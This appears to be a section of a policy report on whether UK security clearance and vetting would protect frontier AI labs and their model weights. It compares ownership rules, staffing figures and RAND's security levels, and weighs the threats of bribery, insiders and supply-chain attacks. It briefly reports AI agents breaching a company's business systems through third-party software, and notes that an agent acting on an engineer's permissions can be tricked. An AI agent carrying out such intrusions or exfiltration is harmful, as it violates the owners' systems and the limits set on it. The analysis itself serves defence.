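With a casting vote, the three British directors could outvote the Americans if the parent asked to see the SECRET images, which would give the material in London some real protection. But the parent would still make many of the decisions the project depends on. It trains the model, decides who can copy the weights and sets the London budget. The British directors could not make it send a newer version of the model or pay for more chips.

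In June 2026, an order from the American government barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models. A similar order could stop British engineers in London from working on a new version of the military-vehicle model, even if they all had British clearance.

Moving the computing to Britain would not necessarily give British directors control of it. Amro Awad, an engineer quoted in the University of Oxford's *Parliament UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026), found with his colleagues that foreign cloud companies own and operate the overwhelming majority of the UK's computing infrastructure. These companies run it through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines.

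The cleared room in London avoids much of this problem because its computers have no outside connection. Once the engineers have copied the weights onto them, the parent cannot switch the model off remotely. The Ministry of Defence could also secure a contractual right to keep using that copy. The board rule therefore works reasonably well for a single project, but it offers little assurance about the lab's main models.

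### How the United States limits foreign owners

The United States has more detailed rules for the same problem. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* manual (2014, last amended in 2021) includes the procedures officials follow when a contractor has foreign owners. A foreign company cannot hold an American facility clearance directly, as the National Security Law Firm's *How Foreign Companies Can Become Cleared Defense Contractors in the U.S* explains. It has to set up an American subsidiary and limit its own influence over it. Officials consider the owner's control and leverage as well as its shareholding.

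Two arrangements are common when a foreign company owns the whole subsidiary:

- **Special security agreement.** The owner keeps seats on the board, but independent American directors with security clearance must outnumber its representatives. A committee of cleared directors and managers oversees classified work. BAE Systems, a British company, runs its main American subsidiary under such an agreement.
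- **Proxy agreement.** The owner hands its voting rights to cleared American citizens whom the government has approved. It keeps a say in only a few major decisions, such as a sale or merger, and the subsidiary must be able to operate as an independent business.

The British board rule is weaker than either. It is based on nationality and residence, and the published version does not require any director to be independent of the owner. A British executive who had spent her whole career at the American parent and owned shares in it would count towards the half.

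A special security agreement would be fairly easy to adapt for the lab. If the parent kept two representatives on the London board, the company would need at least three independent British directors with clearance. ISAC could probably ask for this already, because under the policy it must be satisfied with a supplier's arrangements as a whole.

A proxy agreement would work badly for the lab. The London company could not operate independently without a lasting licence to the weights, its own computing power and a guaranteed budget. Even then, its model would fall behind unless the parent kept sending new versions.

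British and American rules on reporting foreign ownership are more alike. A British supplier must report a foreign stake of 5%. American defence contractors covered by a recent Pentagon instruction must update a form on foreign interests when beneficial ownership changes, and the threshold is also 5%, according to the National Law Review.

### Foreign-owned defence companies in Britain

Foreign-owned companies already do sensitive defence work in the UK. The UK Space Agency's *Clearance and Classification* (2025) names Airbus and Lockheed Martin among the large firms that have long-standing Ministry of Defence contracts and typically employ their own security controllers. Airbus has a European parent company and Lockheed Martin has an American one. Neither is allowed to publish a list of its cleared sites.

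The government publishes some of the conditions it places on takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. One case was the takeover of Ultra PMES, a British company that makes electrical equipment for naval vessels, by ESCO Maritime Solutions, part of an American group. According to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the government required a security sub-committee to supervise operations with national security implications.

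The government also required a plan, subject to its approval, for complying with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These American rules control exports of military technology and can restrict what a British company does with a product that contains American parts or designs. Officials probably wanted to prevent the new owner from accidentally bringing British naval equipment under American control. A lab whose British staff adapt an American model for the armed forces could face a similar problem.

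The ESCO case suggests that the government will accept an American owner for a sensitive supplier and design controls to fit the deal. The comparison with a lab is imperfect, because Ultra PMES was an established British manufacturer with its own products, whereas an AI company's London office may depend on the company's operations in California for its product.

In another case, the government required some board members of Agile Analog, a British chip-design company, to obtain national security vetting. Dechert also describes an order that made Vodafone and Emirates Telecommunications Group set up a national security committee. Ministers can therefore use an investment order to impose some of the controls that apply to a cleared company, but only after a deal gives them a reason to intervene.

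### Residence and nationality

The residence guidance may be a bigger obstacle for a lab's staff than the nationality rules. AISI's *Careers* page says that SC usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and DV at least ten. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of three to ten years, depending on the level. *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, a guide from the recruitment website Security Cleared Jobs, gives five continuous years for SC. The government's current guidance on clearance levels, *National security vetting*, sets no fixed period.

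These figures differ because residence requirements are meant to ensure that vetting officers have enough records to check, and someone who arrived last month has few in Britain. The Cabinet Office says that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar, and that the decision depends on which checks are possible and what information is available.

The guidance can also affect British citizens. A British researcher who has just returned from eight years in San Francisco may find it harder to get DV than an Indian colleague who came to London as a student 12 years ago.

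UK Security Vetting asks about nationality and overseas connections, especially with countries that have difficult relations with the UK, but notes that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". The UK Space Agency is more cautious and tells companies that staff need an "acceptable nationality profile". It gives dual nationality with a restricted country as an example of an unacceptable one, but does not name the restricted countries.

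AISI has had to manage a similar mixture of staff, and it sets vetting requirements job by job. It can hire almost all nationalities for technical jobs, but it restricted who could apply for a *Research Scientist* post on chemical and biological risks because the work required DV. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a two-year post in 2026 that also required eligibility for DV. A lab could divide its staff in the same way, with a small cleared group alongside a much more international one.

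Some American colleagues could join the cleared group as visitors if the US government confirmed their clearance. One Ministry of Defence approval can last up to three years and cover 100 people. But most researchers at a commercial lab probably have no American clearance, and the United States generally gives it only to citizens. A French researcher at the lab's San Francisco office might therefore be unable to qualify through either country.

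### How many AI researchers are foreign

No reliable recent figure seems to exist for the share of foreign nationals among the UK's AI researchers. Business Chief's *UK Companies Lead the Way in AI Leadership*, which draws on the Tech Nation Report 2026, gives totals of 56,000 AI workers and more than 10,000 AI researchers. Any estimate of how many of them are foreign has to rely on less direct evidence.

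Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), which DSIT commissioned, found that 38% of firms, and 41% of those that develop AI commercially, had hired from outside the UK. These are percentages of firms, so a company with one foreign recruit counts as much as one with hundreds. Only 69 firms answered the question, and 93% of all firms surveyed were small or medium-sized, so the results are a poor guide to frontier labs.

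Of the 13 firms in the survey that described problems with overseas recruitment, two named security clearance. In interviews, several organisations complained that residence requirements kept foreign recruits off some defence and government projects. This was a particular difficulty for business development staff, who need to know about all of a firm's work.

Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026), in *Talent in, Talent out*, used online professional profiles to compare AI workforces in different countries. They treated the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where the person came from. By this measure, about half of Germany's AI workers and 64% of Switzerland's were from abroad in 2025. They also cite a figure that 67% of the top AI researchers at American institutions are foreign.

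A frontier lab in London might therefore have a foreign share of between half and two-thirds, but this is a guess based on other countries. The degree measure would also work less well in Britain, because foreigners who came to a British university at 18 would count as British.

The government is trying to attract more foreign specialists. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced a "talent stream" that would refund visa fees and speed up applications, according to City AM's *UK tech faces hiring crunch despite AI visa push*. Many of the specialists who use it will arrive with no recent UK residence and could wait years to work on a SECRET project.

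### A team of 20 and an office of 800

Suppose the lab has 800 employees in London, and every British employee meets the residence guidance. Suppose also that a quarter of the foreign employees have lived in the UK for less than two years, 60% for less than five, and 80% for less than ten. These proportions are invented, but they show how much the number of employees who meet the guidance depends on the level of clearance and on which guidance officials follow.

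| Residence required | Staff who qualify if half are foreign | Staff who qualify if two-thirds are foreign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (AISI's figure for SC) | 700 | 667 |
| 5 years (Security Cleared Jobs' figure for SC) | 560 | 480 |
| 10 years (AISI's figure for DV) | 480 | 373 |

Suppose a SECRET project needs 20 people who know how to adapt a frontier model. Only 100 of the lab's employees have that skill, and two-thirds of them are foreign. About 83 would have lived in the UK long enough for SC under the two-year guidance, but only 47 for DV. If the ministry marked the images UK EYES ONLY, the lab would normally have to choose from its 33 British specialists. It could still fill the team, but the project would take more than half of those 33 away from commercial work.

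Requiring clearance for the whole office would cause more disruption. Under the two-year guidance for SC, 100 to 133 people would have to wait or move to other work. Most of them could apply within two years, although new recruits would keep taking their place. If the government required DV for everyone, 320 to 427 people, or 40% to 53% of the office, would fall short. Some would have to wait most of a decade, and many would probably leave.

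The lab could reduce these numbers by vetting only the people who can copy or change the weights. If that were 200 of the 800, with the same mix of nationalities, between 25 and 33 would not meet the two-year guidance for SC. That is manageable, especially if officials made exceptions for people with good records from friendly countries.

These figures exclude staff in San Francisco who can access the same model weights. Few of those staff will have lived in the UK recently, so British vetting would be a poor way to check them. The lab would need American clearances for the US citizens among them and some other kind of check for the rest.

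### Investors and buyers

Clearance also affects who can invest in a lab. Under Ministry of Defence policy, suppliers with FSC are "critical suppliers to government" for the purposes of the National Security and Investment Act 2021. An investor must therefore get the government's approval before its stake in such a company rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. This applies to both British and foreign investors, and a deal completed without approval is void.

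Ministers can also review some deals that investors do not have to notify. CMS's *National Security Screening for UK Start-ups*, a law firm's guide, explains that a smaller stake may be enough if it gives the investor "material influence" over the company's policy. Selling or licensing an important algorithm or source code to a foreign firm might also be open to review. A licence to use a lab's model weights could raise the same issue.

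The Act and the FSC rules have different thresholds. Suppose a British-owned lab with FSC is raising money from an American fund that owns none of its shares.

| Deal | Must the lab report it under the FSC rules? | Must the fund get approval under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund buys 4% | Not because of the size of the stake, but a new seat on the board would need a report | No |
| The fund buys 6% | Yes | No, though ministers could review the deal if it gave the fund material influence |
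| The fund buys 26% | Yes | Yes |
| The fund buys the whole lab | Yes | Yes |

A large lab could often raise money without mandatory approval, because its shares are spread among many investors and few would end up with more than 25%. A small lab that relied on one main investor would be more likely to need approval. The government has 30 working days to decide whether to examine a notified deal in detail, and a full review takes longer. The delay could be serious for a company that was running out of money. However, FSC might not add this burden, because the Act separately lists certain uses of AI as sensitive, so some labs already have to follow the same procedure.

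An American-owned lab would usually raise money through its parent. A small investment in the parent would not normally need approval just because the parent owns the London company. A buyer that took control of the parent would need approval, because it would also gain indirect control of the London company.

Approval under the Act would not guarantee that the lab kept its classified work, because the new owner does not automatically take over existing government contracts. The contracting authority and ISAC must first be satisfied that the company will still protect the material and meet the conditions for FSC. A buyer that replaced the British directors with its own executives could complete the purchase lawfully and then lose the SECRET contract.

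## Whether clearance would prevent the theft of model weights

Facility Security Clearance (FSC) and vetting would make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place or recruit a spy in a lab's London office. They would do much less to stop hackers, or anyone who reached the lab's model weights through another office, a supplier or a foreign data centre.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a system could probably keep out, and adds protective measures to those of the level below.

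| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at login; a log of who has used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops; outside tests of the defences |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff work with the weights without copying them; a programme to detect insider threats |
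| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks; a rule that nobody works on the system alone |

The most capable states can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 defences are meant to stop, but they attack only a handful of targets with enough effort to require SL5 defences. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

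The scale rests on expert judgement. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from frontier labs but only two specialists in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A lab that adopted every SL4 measure would therefore still not be certain that it could resist an intelligence agency.

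SECRET corresponds roughly to SL3 or SL4, and TOP SECRET to SL5, judging by the attackers the Cabinet Office expects at each tier. But the Cabinet Office wrote its tiers for information that relatively few people need to see, whereas a lab may have to let millions of customers use a model while keeping its weights secret.

### How the controls compare

The clearance system is closest to RAND's recommendations on people, buildings and investors, and weakest on the software and hardware through which people use the weights.

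| Control | RAND's recommendation | Nearest part of the clearance system | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening staff | SL3: background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights | Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV), with formal reviews up to ten or seven years apart | Good on depth, poor on frequency |
| Watching for insiders | SL4: monitoring like that of American nuclear weapons staff | Monitoring under Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA); yearly appraisals for DV holders | Fairly good |
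| Limiting access | SL3: no more than 20 people able to copy the weights | The need-to-know rule | Same principle, but no fixed number |
| Checking investors | SL4: vetting of investors and others with influence | Checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) | Good |
| Guarding buildings | SL3: two locked or staffed barriers before anyone reaches the servers | ISAC's assessment of the site | Probably good, but only at the cleared site |
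| Isolating computers | SL4: separate storage; SL5: an isolated network for most work | Secure networks on dedicated infrastructure for SECRET and TOP SECRET | Good for a cleared room, poor for a model with public users |
| Limiting what leaves | SL3: restrictions in software; SL4: restrictions in hardware | General cyber security checks | Large gap |
| Watching public use | SL3: detection of customers who try to imitate or extract the model | None, because SECRET systems have no public users | Complete gap |
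| Testing defences | SL3: skilled outside teams, some using employee passwords | ISAC's visits every one or two years | Weak |

RAND borrowed some of its measures from the American clearance system. It refers labs to American guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and its SL5 list calls for protection equivalent to that of the most restricted Top Secret material. But RAND says the government does not need to accredit the system. A lab with enough money and expert advice could therefore build these defences without joining a clearance scheme.

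RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to steal model weights. Five involve recruiting, pressuring or planting people, and seven involve getting into buildings or equipment without permission. Vetting and site controls apply most directly to these 12. Most of the other 26 exploit stolen passwords, suppliers, software faults or the model itself.

That count understates the value of vetting, because some methods are much more likely to succeed than others. RAND's experts estimated that one bribery attempt by a capable criminal group had a 60% to 80% chance of bringing the group closer to the weights of a technology company with basic security. For the most capable states, the estimate was above 80%. Those states also had a better than 80% chance of success by getting their own candidate hired, compared with at most 20% for criminals. Vetting is meant to counter bribery and planted candidates,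 and a lab that ignored these threats would leave a serious weakness.

### Copies outside the cleared site

Suppose the lab that adapts its model to find military vehicles obtains FSC for its whole London office. The original weights are still in a rented American data centre, and the lab runs more copies in several countries for its customers.

Even if all the London engineers were vetted, their colleagues in San Francisco might have the same access to the weights without any British clearance. Technicians at the data centres work for other companies, and the lab depends on outside suppliers for some of its software. A thief could target any of these people or companies without entering the London office.

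An AI agent may write and run code using an engineer's permissions, and there is no equivalent of SC for software. Clearing the engineer does not rule out someone else tricking or tampering with the agent.

Weights may also end up in less secure places inside a lab. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, but expected labs to keep them increasingly in data centres. The British site's controls would not cover a laptop in San Francisco.

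Clearing the London office would protect only the weights stored there or accessible from there. The lab could improve security further by cutting off London's access to the original weights, but British researchers might then be unable to do much of their work, and the American copy would be as exposed as before.

Chinese spies stole many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and using that access to reach others, according to a February 2024 talk by the head of Palisade Research, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. American defence contractors already had a clearance system, though they probably kept much of the stolen material on unclassified networks, where a lab would also keep its commercial weights.

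RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second. The developers, Meta and the French company Mistral, had each given people outside the company access to the model, so vetting their own employees would not have prevented either leak.

### Insiders at AI companies

In March 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors alleged that he had moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described the chips and computer systems Google used for AI, rather than model weights.

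Prosecutors said that Ding was dealing with the Chinese companies while he worked at Google, so a background check before Google hired him might have found nothing. A British clearance would have required him to report important changes in his circumstances, but the authorities would have relied on him to be honest or on someone else to notice. Strict limits on what he could copy would not have relied on his honesty or on anyone noticing.

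The second case has not yet gone to trial. OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room on 30 September 2026, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers on 9 October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

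The former OpenAI engineer charged in the bugging case pleaded not guilty in November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and faces up to five years in prison if convicted. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his trial would begin on 20 January.

Prosecutors allege that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer says the official is related to her by marriage and that she left the United States because of a visa problem, 凤凰网 reported. British vetting officers ask about foreign connections, so they might have looked into such contacts. But that would have helped only if the contacts existed when he applied and he disclosed them, or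 if MI5 already knew about them.

The controls at a cleared site might have helped more than vetting. According to the criminal complaint, office cameras showed the engineer about six times in September near the room, which he was not authorised to use. The room had no camera at the time. RAND's SL3 measures include searching the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month. A company with FSC must control who enters the areas where it does classified work, though it might not apply those controls to an ordinary meeting room.

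### Insiders with clearance

People who have passed government vetting also steal secrets. Hasaan Arshad, a student on a placement at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took top secret data home in 2022. His access would normally have required DV. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to an offence under the Computer Misuse Act and went to prison. A computer system that prevented him from removing the data would have protected it, whatever his motives.

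RAND's examples of insider spying include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, and Ana Montes, an American defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. Both held high clearances for years while they passed on secrets.

Colleagues sometimes notice that something is wrong. RAND cites an American defence study of people convicted of taking protected information between 1985 and 2017, which found that in almost 40% of cases somebody had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. This supports the kind of training and reporting that IPSA requires, but also suggests that a lab cannot rely on colleagues alone, since in most cases they apparently noticed nothing.

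Cases like these show that vetting can fail, but not how often it works. Vetting may stop a dangerous applicant before they gain access to secrets, and it may discourage others from applying. Cleared people also have access to the material that spies most want, so they will appear in many espionage cases even if vetting greatly reduces the risk.

A better test would compare similar employees with and without vetting. Governments could not reasonably leave a random group of people with TOP SECRET access unvetted for an experiment. They could compare people who narrowly passed with people who passed easily, but the British government does not publish the data outside researchers would need. RAND found it unclear how well integrity tests, another way of assessing employees, predict misconduct, although at least some forms of these tests discourage it.

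Vetting also creates records that spies could steal. The head of Palisade Research described how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million American government personnel records, including security questionnaires. Such forms ask about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, and an intelligence service could use the answers to pressure people. If the British government vetted hundreds of lab engineers, it would hold similar information on the people foreign services most wanted to recruit. This risk is a reason to vet only those whose access justifies it, though it isn't a decisive objection to vetting.

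### Attacks from outside

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, advised technology start-ups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors" and to improve their cyber security. *'Expect to be spied on'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that MI5 had also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre with experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre will study threats from AI, such as its use by hackers and terrorists. Cleared employees at a lab could read more of the centre's warnings, but the lab would still need the engineers and equipment to act on them.

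That same month, Anthropic confirmed an intrusion that did not depend on recruiting an employee. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic said the intrusion was limited and had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

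Vetting Anthropic's staff would not have prevented this, because the weakness was in software. FSC for one British office would probably not have prevented it either, unless the accreditation also covered the company's ordinary business systems. The outcome is consistent with good separation between those systems and the weights, but does not prove that a more determined attacker would have failed.

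The records could still help someone steal weights. Salaries and internal messages may reveal who works on important projects, who has a grievance and who might accept a bribe. Vetting and staff monitoring could then make it harder to recruit these employees, even though neither had stopped the original intrusion.

The case also raises a problem with using RAND's 2024 levels today. AI agents may since have given small groups of attackers some of the abilities of larger ones, so measures that were adequate against criminal gangs in 2024 may no longer stop all of them. Labs and governments therefore need to keep testing the defences as well as checking them against a list.

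A lack of known thefts by foreign states would be only weak evidence that labs are safe. RAND found that most long-running intrusions by sophisticated attackers go undiscovered for years. National security experts also told its researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state operations.

### How secure the labs are now

Most public estimates of where the labs fall on RAND's scale come from outsiders. The head of Palisade Research, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at about SL3. The labs may have improved, but the difference is small enough that it may only reflect different judgements.

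Some labs' plans fell well short of the top levels. IFP reported that Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. It also reported that OpenAI had made no specific security commitments for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have since adopted stricter plans.

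In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of its most capable model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It aimed to stop criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, rather than the most capable states. A lab with that aim would need much more than cleared staff to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service.

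### What clearance would add to better engineering

If a foreign intelligence service bribed one of the lab's London engineers who had access to the model weights, she might be able to copy them all before anybody noticed. Vetting would have helped only if the officers had rejected her or her manager had become suspicious in time.

Suppose the lab has adopted RAND's SL3 measures. An approved researcher can run experiments on the weights, but the system limits how much data she can take out. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may remove one gigabyte a month. At that rate, she would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. A thief might need only part of the model or a compressed copy, so RAND advises labs to assume that its useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size. She would still need more than eight years to take a tenth.

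Ten engineers working together could steal the weights in ten months, so the lab would also have to limit how many people have access to them and watch for unusual activity. The same limits would apply to a hacker who stole an engineer's password or an AI agent that used her account. Vetting offers narrower protection because it reduces only the chance that the engineer herself will turn against the lab.

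Some of RAND's experts believed that limits on outgoing data would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, but others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. Many existing research tools need full access to the weights, so a lab would have to rebuild them or move the work to an isolated room. These limits also would not stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers to customers.

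Reaching SL5 would be far more expensive. The head of Palisade Research guessed that it might take about a third of an AI company's budget. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* argues that AI data centres need their own standards, which engineers can update and which let researchers work productively. Existing rules for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems could be a useful starting point, but the government could not apply them unchanged to a frontier lab.

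Vetting the most important staff would be much cheaper and quicker than the more difficult engineering needed to protect model weights, but ministers or executives might mistakenly treat a cleared workforce as a substitute for that engineering.

Good engineering would also make vetting more useful. RAND's SL3 measures would allow no more than 20 people to copy the weights and no more than 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. A few others would write the security software or approve changes to it. The lab could then concentrate vetting on perhaps 100 people across all its offices. Copying the weights would require more than one person's approval, so a spy would have to recruit or deceive several of these people.

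Vetting matters more for protecting what researchers know than for protecting model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A researcher can reveal some of these in a short conversation, which limits on network connections would not prevent. The device in OpenAI's conference room could have recorded such conversations but not copied a model's weights.
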